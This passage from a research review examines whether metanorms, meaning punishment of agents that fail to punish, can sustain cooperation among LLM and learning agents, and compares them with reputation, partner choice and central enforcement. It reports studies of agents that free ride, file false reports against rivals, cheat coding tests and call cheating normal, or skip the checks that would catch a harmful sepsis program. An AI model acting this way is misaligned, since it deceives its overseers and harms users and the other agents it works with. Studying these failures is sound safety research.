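- A moralist cooperates and punishes defectors, agents that don't punish defectors, and agents that don't punish those non-punishers.

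After each meal, the agents decided whom to scold for defecting, and then whom to scold for not scolding. Each agent next compared its payoff with that of a randomly chosen agent and adopted the other's strategy with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(other agent's payoff − own payoff)).

An agent therefore has about an 88 percent chance of copying another agent whose payoff is 2 points higher, and a 50 percent chance if their payoffs are equal.

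Warnakulasuriya et al. tried two starting mixtures. With each, they ran three ten-meal simulations. In one, the model chose the size of the losses. In another, a punished agent lost three times as much as the punisher, and in the third, it lost six times as much.

| Starting mixture | Losses left to the model | Loss ratio of 3 to 1 | Loss ratio of 6 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 moralists, 2 cooperator-punishers, 1 easy-going, 2 reluctant | Reluctant cooperators take over | Moralists and cooperator-punishers remain | Moralists take over |
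| 2 moralists, 2 cooperator-punishers, 1 easy-going, 3 reluctant | Reluctant cooperators take over | Moralists take over | Moralists and cooperator-punishers remain |

The reluctant cooperators disappeared whenever the researchers set the losses, but won when the model chose the losses itself. Warnakulasuriya et al. suggest that the model's penalties were too small to deter defection. Letting agents choose the size of a punishment could therefore undo the effect of telling them to punish.

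All six simulations started with moralists, so none shows what would have happened without metapunishment, and the moralists' two victories can't be taken as support for metanorms. Once the defectors had gone, moralists and cooperator-punishers had nobody to punish and earned the same. The odds of copying the other strategy were then 50-50, and with eight agents one strategy can easily displace the other by chance.

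The experiment supports the idea that a disposition to punish is simple to specify. One sentence in the moralist's prompt covers defectors, bystanders and those who tolerate bystanders. Axelrod avoided this regress only by giving agents a single vengefulness trait. The agents followed their strategies reliably, ordering the right meal every time. But they were following instructions, which doesn't show that they found enforcement worthwhile, and they responded to payoffs only through the copying formula.

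Simulations of this kind are also too slow to show much about the long run. Each meal took about 15 minutes to simulate. At that speed, 300,000 generations, roughly the number Axelrod's norm took to approach collapse, would take more than eight years.

### Choosing a group that can punish

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let agents decide whether to punish, whereas the restaurant agents had their willingness to punish written into their prompts. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group where nobody could. It then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The program multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally within the group.

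Members of the sanctioning group had another 20 tokens to spend on each other. An agent could give up one token to add one to another member's earnings or to remove three. The prompts explained the rules without suggesting any goal or norm.

| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Choices of the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
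| People in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 | Almost none by the end |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
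| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

The last five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the other four models, and o1-mini's cooperation collapsed. o1-mini's stated reasons included the argument that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff where nobody could punish it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning can make agents less cooperative.

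The evidence for that is weaker than the table suggests. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and they differed from the other models in more than reasoning length. The best-controlled comparison is between o3-mini's three reasoning-effort settings. Average contributions rose with effort, but the highest setting had only one run and produced many free riders. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are far more capable.

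The way agents enforced cooperation may matter more. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, while people punished more often than they rewarded. Two agents that reward each other with a token both break even, whereas a punishment takes a total of four tokens from the punisher and the target. Agents can also reward each other when everybody cooperates, so their willingness to enforce would still be tested during long periods without violations, unlike under Axelrod's metanorm. But an agent that rewards everyone automatically may not be enforcing anything.

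No metanorm could develop in this game because agents received new identifiers every round, so nobody could single out a member who had left punishment to others.

### When the option to punish makes things worse

Bin Tareaf tested open-weight models, most of them small, on a public goods game like Fehr and Gächter's. Eleven models had enough data to compare. In the game without punishment, seven of them contributed more at the end than at the start, three did not change and one contributed less. So ten of the eleven did not show the decline that punishment reverses among people.

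Adding punishment lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could compare, at worst by about half of the endowment. The models that spent most on punishment had the largest falls, while the two that never punished, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, contributed as much as before. This correlation could mean that punishing discouraged contributors or that falling contributions provoked more punishment. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, likewise found that punishment did not increase cooperation among Qwen 2.5 models, whose agents often punished high contributors.

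Such results can depend on trivial features of the prompt. In Bin Tareaf's Prisoner's Dilemma, reversing the order of the two listed actions cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. One model's behaviour under one prompt is therefore a poor guide to language-model agents in general.

High contributions don't establish that a norm exists either. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) asked agents after every round what contribution was typical and what contribution was socially acceptable. They used GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen 2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, in populations of twelve. Asking these questions raised contributions in all four models, by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens out of 10, because each agent's answers became part of its next prompt. In every model except GPT-4o-mini, agents that had contributed less than they considered acceptable tended to contribute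 more in the next round.

Agents also rated one another, and low ratings reduced an agent's chances of a good place in later groups. Low contributors received worse ratings, but this barely changed what they contributed next. Most of the cooperation in these populations seems to come from the models' own standards and from discussion, and little from peer pressure. This makes them a poor test of whether punishment can sustain cooperation among agents inclined to defect.

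### When agents report their competitors

Ye and Steinhardt's July 2026 study included agents inclined to break the rules. Marketing agents competed for votes from simulated social media users, chatbot services competed for users' preference, and fishing companies shared a lake whose fish stock regrew. The prompts stated norms adapted from real policies, such as Meta's advertising standards. Any agent could report another, and an agent removed from the system earned nothing for the rest of the run.

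Half of the agents in each population were bad actors. Some were copies of Qwen3-Next-80B fine-tuned on bad medical advice and insecure code, data unrelated to the three settings. Others were prompted to win at all costs, and some versions of the prompt included hints or instructions to misuse the reports.

The simplest mechanism removed every reported agent. As expected, the fine-tuned bad actors broke the norms much more often than the good agents, but in the marketing and chatbot settings they also filed many false reports, so compliant agents were removed almost as fast as violators. In the fishery, the bad actors reported mostly real violations. Ye and Steinhardt point out that a marketing agent benefits when any competitor is removed, while a fishing company gains most from stopping those who overfish.

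Having a small language model check each report before acting on it improved the results in all twelve combinations of setting and type of bad actor. The most dependable mechanism also kept a reliability score for each agent. Reports from low-scoring agents counted for less, and each further false report lowered the score more than the last, so an agent could not mix true and false reports indefinitely. This mechanism came first or second in eleven of the twelve combinations. Removing false reporters outright worked better against some openly abusive agents, but in one setting worked worse than removing agents at random, partly because honest agents sometimes make mistakes.

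The main measure was how many violators and how many compliant agents each mechanism removed. The results show that peer reports can help remove violators, but not whether the threat of removal made the remaining agents behave better.

Agents here had too much reason to accuse each other, rather than too little as in second-order free riding, because they lost nothing by reporting and could eliminate a rival. They faced no penalty for staying silent. If the designers had added one, as Axelrod's metanorm requires, honest agents would have had more reason to report doubtful cases, and bad actors could have accused their rivals of ignoring violations as well as committing them.

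### Will an agent speak up about a teammate?

When agents have no rival to eliminate, their willingness to enforce depends heavily on the model. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, gave teams of three agents coding tasks in which one test contradicted the instructions, so that only cheating could pass every test. In some teams, a scripted fourth member announced that it had cheated and that everyone did. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 agents mostly mentioned this member's cheating in their final reports, while the other five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, rarely did. Telling the team that a human auditor was reading its chat made no significant difference to how often agents mentioned the cheating.

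The announcement also affected what agents treated as a violation. Across all seven models, 66 percent of agents cheated after the fourth member said that it had cheated, compared with 63 percent when it was silent and 56 percent when it said that it had reported the faulty test honestly. Among agents that cheated, 14 percent of those that had heard the fourth member admit cheating called cheating normal, often describing it as the team's norm, compared with 3 percent when the fourth member said nothing. One message can thus slightly change what agents treat as a violation, which Vinitsky and colleagues' agents needed a record of sanctions to learn, and it can teach bad norms as well as good ones.

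Models seem to respond most strongly to misconduct when they are asked to take part in it. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested 18 current models in small teams, counting only tasks that a model could solve alone. In some tests, a scripted teammate falsified or hid a result and asked the model to go along. The flagship models of Anthropic (Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1), OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol) and Google (Gemini 4 Argon) reported the misconduct every time. In other tests, the team needed something that was nobody's job, and no one asked the model to act. Those five models did what was needed in only 54 to 87 percent of these tests. Claude Haiku 5.5 reported misconduct 86 percent of the time but took the initiative only 5 percent of the time.

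Agents also punish more often when they are observed, at least in simulations of human behaviour. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, a 2025 study of punishment by onlookers, 65 percent of agents punished a selfish act when others could observe their decision, and 49 percent when others could not. These agents had distinct personas. Without personas, every agent punished, so a designer could change how often agents punish by changing the prompt.

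Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, provides some evidence of enforcement outside the laboratory. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) reports that agents endorsed posts more often than they objected to them, but that objections made up a larger share of replies when a post urged readers to act. *MoltNet* (2026) reports that when one kind of automated post flooded the site in February 2026, agents complained in 30 of the 60 communities that discussed the flood but were not affected by it. However, an agent gives up almost nothing by complaining, and neither study reports agents criticising others for failing to complain.

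### Teams in which nobody checks

An agent can only punish a violation it has noticed. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that agents in teams often don't look for violations. It compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model and working towards the same goal.

One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. No program could do both on these patients, so the agents had to choose which goal to give up. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 points with Opus 4.6, and 5 points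 or less with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1.

Another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did each of these less often than single agents. Across the five models, these behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the difference between single agents and teams. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why people in a crowd fail to help in an emergency. They attribute it to agents keeping to their assigned part of the work, which is often what a user wants.

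The result did not fully carry over to a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at 3 points, and the same behaviours explained less of the difference. All the models were Claude models, so the size of the problem in other models is unknown.

Having agents review one another's work did not consistently close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. In the sepsis task, every programmer was told that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem it saw, whoever had caused it. That instruction, the closest these experiments come to a scheme that relies on every bystander, did not consistently close the gap either.

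Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code, worked much better, raising the share of sepsis cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points over an ordinary team. When the manager also wrote a safety specification for everyone, the gain was 32 points, and this combination was the most reliable across both programming tasks.

These agents shared a goal, and no rule imposed a loss on them for intervening, so they were not second-order free riders in the usual sense. Metapunishment corrects agents that see a violation but decide that punishing it isn't worth the loss. Many of these teams failed before that point, because no agent ran the test that would have revealed the harm.

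A metanorm could even make that failure more common. In Axelrod's game, agents see violations by chance and cannot choose to look away. Agents that can choose would learn that whoever finds a problem must either give up some reward to act on it or risk punishment for letting it pass, while an agent that never checks avoids both. A designer would have to count not checking as a violation too, and in a team of nine it is hard to say which agent should have checked unless one was named in advance.

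## Is this simpler than reputation, partner choice or a central enforcer?

One mechanism can be simpler than another because the designer has less to specify, agents have less to observe or learn, or the group loses less payoff in running it. A disposition to punish violations is easy to specify in a prompt but hard to learn from rewards unless a designer ensures that agents earn more reward by punishing than by not punishing.

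The main alternatives to metanorms assign the work of enforcement differently. Under indirect reciprocity, agents help only those with a good reputation. With partner choice, agents decide whom to deal with, so defectors may run out of partners. A central enforcer punishes on the group's behalf, usually with resources that members contributed beforehand.

| Mechanism | What the designer specifies | What agents observe | What agents learn | What it costs to run |
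|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metanorm | What counts as a violation and as a failure to punish one | Violations, and how witnesses respond | To comply, punish and metapunish | Little when violations are rare, a great deal when they are common |
| Indirect reciprocity | A rule for assigning reputations | Each other's reputations | Whom to help | The help that agents withhold from those in bad standing |
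| Partner choice | A way to change partners, and usually a reputation rule | The records of possible partners | Whom to choose, and how to stay attractive | The dealings that agents give up by avoiding others |
| Central enforcer | Violations, fines, contributions and who collects them | Little, if the enforcer can see violations itself | To comply and to pay | A regular payment, even when nobody breaks the rules |

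### Punishment and partner choice in one experiment

Dasgupta and Musolesi compared several of these mechanisms in the 2025 version of their study. Groups of five agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for 2,000 episodes. At the start of each episode, every agent got a partner for ten rounds, either assigned at random or chosen by the agent after seeing everyone's reputation. The chosen agent could not refuse, so popular agents played more often.

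Agents could punish after every round. Under direct punishment, each partner decided whether to punish the other. Under third-party punishment, two outsiders each decided whether to punish one of the partners. A third arrangement allowed both. The researchers ran each arrangement 20 times with partner choice and 20 times without it.

The agents used deep Q-learning, with one neural network for deciding whether to cooperate and another for deciding whether to punish. Agents that could choose partners needed a third.

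The program also kept a public reputation score for every agent. An agent gained 1 point for cooperating and lost 1 for defecting. It gained 2 for punishing a defector and lost 3 for punishing a cooperator.

Punishment took 3 points of reward from its target, and an agent that punished a cooperator lost 10 points. An agent that punished a defector lost 3 points overall in one version of the experiment and gained 2 in the other.

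| Who can punish | Outcome if punishing a defector loses 3 points | Outcome if punishing a defector gains 2 points | Group's total reward in the profitable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | Defection | With partner choice, about 10 percent still defect; slightly more without it | Highest |
| Outsiders | Defection | Slightly more cooperation | In between |
| Both | Defection | Most cooperation, reached soonest | Lowest |

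When agents lost points for punishing defectors, they stopped punishing and ended up defecting in all six combinations. In theory, a punisher could recover its loss if a better reputation brought it better partners. That did not happen here, so reputation and partner choice together did not solve second-order free riding.

One reason may be that agents chose partners more for cooperating than for punishing. In the profitable version, they learned to pick cooperators almost every time but did not generally prefer agents that punished. Only groups limited to direct punishment learned to prefer agents that punished defectors but not cooperators.

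The success of the profitable version is weaker evidence for punishment than it looks, because the designers supplied the reward and defined what counted as a just punishment. The experiment also does not compare a metanorm with its alternatives, because agents could not punish each other for failing to punish.

It does show that the mechanism with the most cooperation can also lose agents the most points. Agents in groups with both kinds of punishment had twice as many chances to punish and never entirely stopped punishing cooperators. Each such mistake took 13 points from the group, 10 from the punisher and 3 from the target. Under direct punishment alone, agents rarely punished once they had learned to cooperate, so they kept more of what they earned.

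Direct punishment was slower to work, however. Agents often punished cooperators during roughly the first 140 episodes, and cooperation rose sharply only around episode 350. The comparison with third-party punishment is also not quite equal, because Dasgupta and Musolesi gave each mechanism the information that suited it best. Agents saw reputations when deciding whether to cooperate in groups with third-party punishment, but not in groups with only direct punishment.

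The finding most favourable to punishing violations as they occur is that groups did better when punishers saw only what the two players had just done, which is simpler to judge than an agent's whole record. When punishers also saw reputations, groups ended up defecting under both direct and third-party punishment.

### Helping agents in good standing

Dasgupta and Musolesi also removed punishment and partner choice, so agents decided how to treat a partner based on its reputation and their last moves. Every agent ended up defecting. But learning agents can cooperate through reputation under some conditions, which Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked out mathematically in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*.

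In the basic game, an agent can give up *c* points to give another agent a larger number of points, *b*. Each agent is in either good or bad standing. Under the simplest rule, called image scoring, an agent gains good standing by helping and bad standing by refusing. Others see its standing with probability *q* and otherwise treat it as good.

Suppose everyone helps agents in good standing and refuses the rest. An agent that refuses to help a good partner saves *c* points now but is in bad standing at its next encounter. The next partner notices with probability *q* and withholds *b* points. If the discount factor is γ, the agent's expected loss is γ*qb*, so helping is worthwhile if

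γ*q* > *c*/*b*.

If *b* is 5, *c* is 1 and agents value the future almost as much as the present, partners need to notice a bad reputation slightly more than one time in five. If *b* is 2, they need to notice it more than half the time.

Geng and colleagues tested this with 100 Q-learning agents that started out refusing to help anyone. With a benefit of 5, a cost of 1 and reputations visible 90 percent of the time, the agents learned to help those in good standing. But they had to learn only this half of the strategy, because the program made them refuse anyone in bad standing.

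Refusing help has an advantage over the punishments in Axelrod's game, because the enforcer saves points instead of losing them. Image scoring undermines this advantage because an agent that refuses to help a defector falls into bad standing itself, whatever its reason for refusing.

A more precise rule also uses the recipient's standing. Under stern judging, for example, an agent earns good standing by helping a recipient in good standing or refusing to help one in bad standing, and earns bad standing by doing the opposite. An agent that helps a defector therefore loses its good standing, and the next agent penalises it by withholding help.

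This works much like a metanorm. As with Coleman's investment bankers, the same sanction applies at every level, and the enforcer still gives up little at each one. Geng and colleagues found that eight rules that excuse justified refusals can sustain cooperation if γ exceeds *c*/*b* and agents can almost always see reputations. In their simulations, agents that began by always defecting could learn the strategy that goes with each rule.

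The drawback of this arrangement is the information it requires. To judge a refusal, an observer has to know who refused whom and whether the recipient deserved it, which depends on earlier judgments. If agents form their own opinions, one may consider a refusal justified while another considers it an offence. The second will then refuse to help the first, and the disagreement can spread.

Gossip reduces disagreement between agents' opinions. *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability* (Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos) models gossip as a series of rounds, in each of which a randomly chosen agent adopts another's opinions. In a population of 100, disagreement falls to about 37 percent of its original level after 100 rounds and to 5 percent after 300. The model assumes that agents pass on their opinions honestly.

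Someone also has to choose the rule. A rule that depends on both the action and the recipient's standing must cover four cases, so there are 16 possible rules. Pires and colleagues trained a central program to choose among them for a population of 100 agents that copied successful strategies. The program received a reward for cooperation but could not observe the agents' strategies. It could guide the population to cooperation from only a narrow range of starting points when it observed one interaction per step, but from a much wider range when it observed 1,000.

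Choosing the rule for judging others at random at each step produced much less cooperation than keeping either image scoring or stern judging throughout. The designer of a reputation system therefore still has to specify a norm, in the form of that judging rule, and a poor one can make the whole system fail.

Geng and colleagues analysed four other routes to cooperation, some of which need less information. In one, agents that meet repeatedly can cooperate if they and their partner made the same choice in the last round, and defect otherwise. They need to remember only that round, and with a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, they will keep cooperating if γ is above one quarter.

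Agents may not need to know anything about each other if defection visibly damages their environment. In one version, the benefit of help drops from 5 points to 2 after any defection and recovers once both agents cooperate. This gives the agents reason to cooperate if the discount factor γ is above one third. The approach is simple for both designer and agents, but it works only where the damage is quick, visible and reversible.

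Cooperation also becomes harder to sustain in larger groups, where each member has less influence over the environment. In a public goods game where contributions are multiplied by 2.8 in good conditions and 1.2 in bad ones, cooperation is stable under the formula only in groups of four or fewer.

The fifth route is chance. When agents learn from small samples of experience, random variation can shift them from defection to cooperation if both are already stable outcomes. Geng and colleagues leave punishment to future work, so we cannot tell from their results whether a metanorm would need more or less favourable conditions than these routes do.

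### Leaving defectors without partners

Partner choice can work without punishment. Dasgupta and Musolesi cite an earlier experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues in which deep Q-learning agents chose partners by reputation and learned to cooperate. But in Dasgupta and Musolesi's own experiment, groups whose agents could also choose partners by reputation defected when agents lost points for punishing.

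The two systems recorded reputation differently, which may explain the contrast. In the earlier experiment, an agent's reputation depended only on its latest action, so a single defection could drive partners away. In the later one, reputation accumulated over the agent's lifetime, so an agent that had cooperated 1,000 times could defect for ten rounds and lose only 10 of its 1,000 points. With a short memory, though, an agent could cooperate occasionally to attract a partner and then exploit it.

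A 2017 adaptation of Axelrod's metanorms game let agents choose whom to interact with. One part of the study worked out which arrangements are stable when behaviour is fixed, and another simulated agents that chose the behaviour that maximised their expected payoff. Some populations fell into anarchy, while others became a "police state" of agents that cooperated and enforced the norm. Another outcome was a "corrupt police" state, in which a single enforcer punished every defector while defecting against the others.

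Corrupt enforcers are a problem for any scheme that checks only whether agents punish violators, because they do exactly what a metanorm requires. Letting agents choose their partners does not necessarily remove corrupt enforcers.

Competition for partners can also distort punishment. Dasgupta and Musolesi cite evidence that people punish high cooperators more when they are competing to be chosen, apparently to make themselves look better by comparison. Ye and Steinhardt's marketing agents filed false reports against competitors for a similar reason.

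Avoiding a defector also protects only those who can get away from it. An agent that cheats its trading partners will suffer if nobody trades with it, but a company that overfishes a shared lake harms the other companies whether or not they deal with it. Partner choice and refusing help therefore work better for exchanges between pairs than for shared resources, unless agents can exclude the offender from the resource.

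### Making enforcement cheaper

A group that keeps peer punishment can try to make each fine more effective. *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2025) simulated agents on a square grid, each playing in five overlapping groups of five. Some defected and some contributed without punishing. Conventional punishers contributed and imposed a fixed fine on defectors, while norm-responsive punishers doubled both the fine and its cost in groups where at least half the members contributed.

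In the main test, each contribution was multiplied by 2.5, and a punisher lost 0.4 points for every basic fine it imposed. Defectors no longer dominated the population once the basic fine reached about 0.46 points. When Lee and colleagues reversed the rule so that responsive punishers doubled their fines in groups where most members defected, the threshold rose to about 0.54 points.

The proposed explanation for the difference is what happens at the boundary between cooperators and defectors. Heavier fines there help cooperators spread, and each new cooperator can push a neighbouring group past the halfway mark, which triggers heavier fines there too. Punishers that double their fines deep inside defecting areas lose more points and win over few neighbours.

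Lee and colleagues describe the gap as a 15 percent saving over uniform punishment, but they compare against the reversed rule. The comparison also does not show that enforcement takes fewer points overall. At a basic fine of 0.46, a responsive punisher in a cooperative group imposes a fine of 0.92 points and loses 0.8 points each time. In a mostly defecting group, it loses as many points as a conventional punisher.

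The rule is also more complicated than punishing every violation equally. Agents have to count the contributors in each group, and the designer has to decide at what point fines increase and by how much. The simulated agents copied successful neighbours, so the study doesn't show whether agents could learn such a rule from their own rewards.

Agents can also reduce the burden of enforcement by replacing some punishments with milder signals. *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) simulated a pandemic among 100 Q-learning agents, 30 of them initially infected. The agents could stay at home or visit a park, a café or a vaccination clinic. A built-in norm barred visibly ill agents from public places, and healthy agents could force violators into quarantine.

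In some societies, healthy agents could also respond more softly, by showing an emotion, which the target experienced as a small immediate penalty, or by sending a message warning of quarantine. A hint, such as acting coldly, served as both an immediate penalty and a warning. The researchers kept total communication about equal, so softer signals replaced nearly half of the forced quarantines.

| How healthy agents respond | Infected agents staying home | Healthy agents at the end | Vaccinated agents |
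|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 61% | 46% | 82% |
| Quarantine only | 96% | 78% | 37% |
| Quarantine and messages | 95% | 76% | 35% |
| Quarantine and emotions | 95% | 67% | 33% |
| Quarantine and hints | 99% | 98% | 94% |

Hints produced the best results on every measure, but they raised compliance with the norm only slightly, since it was already at 95 or 96 percent in the other societies with enforcement. They made a large difference to vaccination, which the norm did not require. Vaccination rates were lower in three of the societies with enforcement than in the one without it, perhaps because agents that feared quarantine avoided the clinic along with other public places.

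The advantage of hints may also have little to do with their mildness. In the simulation, agents could learn from both a warning and an immediate penalty when they received a hint, but from only the penalty when they received an emotion and only the warning when they received a message. Tzeng and colleagues also assume that all signals are honest and that agents can interpret them. The listed rewards include no loss for the sender of a hint or a sanction, so the simulation cannot show whether softer signals would reduce second-order free riding.

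Some evidence from people suggests that words can make punishment more effective. *Punish and Voice* (2013), which included an experiment with 144 students in Valencia, found that cooperation was higher and more stable when punishment came with a message about the norm. A message is easy to send, but it must still come with a penalty if some agents care only about their payoffs.

### Paying a central enforcer in advance

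In pool punishment, the economists' term for central enforcement, members are asked to pay into a fund before the game begins, and the fund then fines free riders. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues compared this with punishment by individual members in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (2010).

Suppose the four players in Fehr and Gächter's game each pay 1 token per round into such a fund. If everyone contributes to the common project, each player ends the round with 31 tokens, instead of the 32 they would have under peer punishment, which costs nothing when nobody free rides. If A free rides, a lone punisher can remove A's gain for 4 tokens, the same amount the group pays into the fund every round. At these prices, peer punishment is cheaper unless somebody free rides in nearly every round.

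The fund costs more, but it lets the group see who supports enforcement. If C does not pay in, the others can tell immediately, even if nobody has free ridden for years. *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (2012) calls this visibility an important advantage of collecting the money first. Under a metanorm, C looks the same as a willing punisher until a violation occurs, and this weakness ended the norm in long runs of Axelrod's game.

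The fund usually has to use this information. *Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games* (2011) summarises work by Sigmund and colleagues on populations where anyone can meet anyone. In that work, punishers who pay into a fund lose out to those who punish individually unless the fund also fines members who don't pay. Simulations of agents that interact only with neighbours have given conflicting results on whether such fines are necessary. The 2012 study found that the fines were necessary, but *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment* (2011) found that spatial patterns could keep the fund going without them.

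People seem willing to pay for central enforcement. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) found that most participants chose a shared punishment fund over individual punishment when the fund punished both defectors and cooperators who did not pay into it. They chose the fund even though they had to pay into it when there were no defectors.

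Getting a punishment fund started is harder. Sigmund reports that in the models it emerges only if individuals can opt out of the game. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (2015) explains that even then it rarely emerges in very large populations, and proposes adding a second fund that rewards cooperation. The rewards attract enough support to establish the punishment fund and eventually disappear.

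The designer of a closed system can skip this stage by building in an enforcer. A program that detects violations and deducts points is probably simpler than a metanorm in every respect except the amount of monitoring required, because agents only need to learn to comply. The designer has to specify what counts as a violation, but designers also had to do this in most of the peer-punishment experiments.

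The case for a metanorm is stronger where no one controls the whole system. Dasgupta and Musolesi note that the members of a peer-to-peer network may not agree on a central punisher they all trust, and that their interactions may be too fast or too numerous for a central punisher to handle. Rival companies whose agents share a market could also struggle to agree, since each would worry that an enforcer would favour the others or take bribes.

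Models with a trusted authority also end the regress of enforcement partly by assumption. The 2015 study points out that models of pool punishment give the authority exclusive control over rewards and penalties, which rules out free riding above the second order. In practice, somebody still has to check that the authority does its job.

The two approaches can be combined, as in Ye and Steinhardt's most dependable mechanism. The agents' reports supplied information that a central enforcer might lack, and no agent had to give up any of its own payoff to punish another. The agents still had to trust the program that evaluated their reports.
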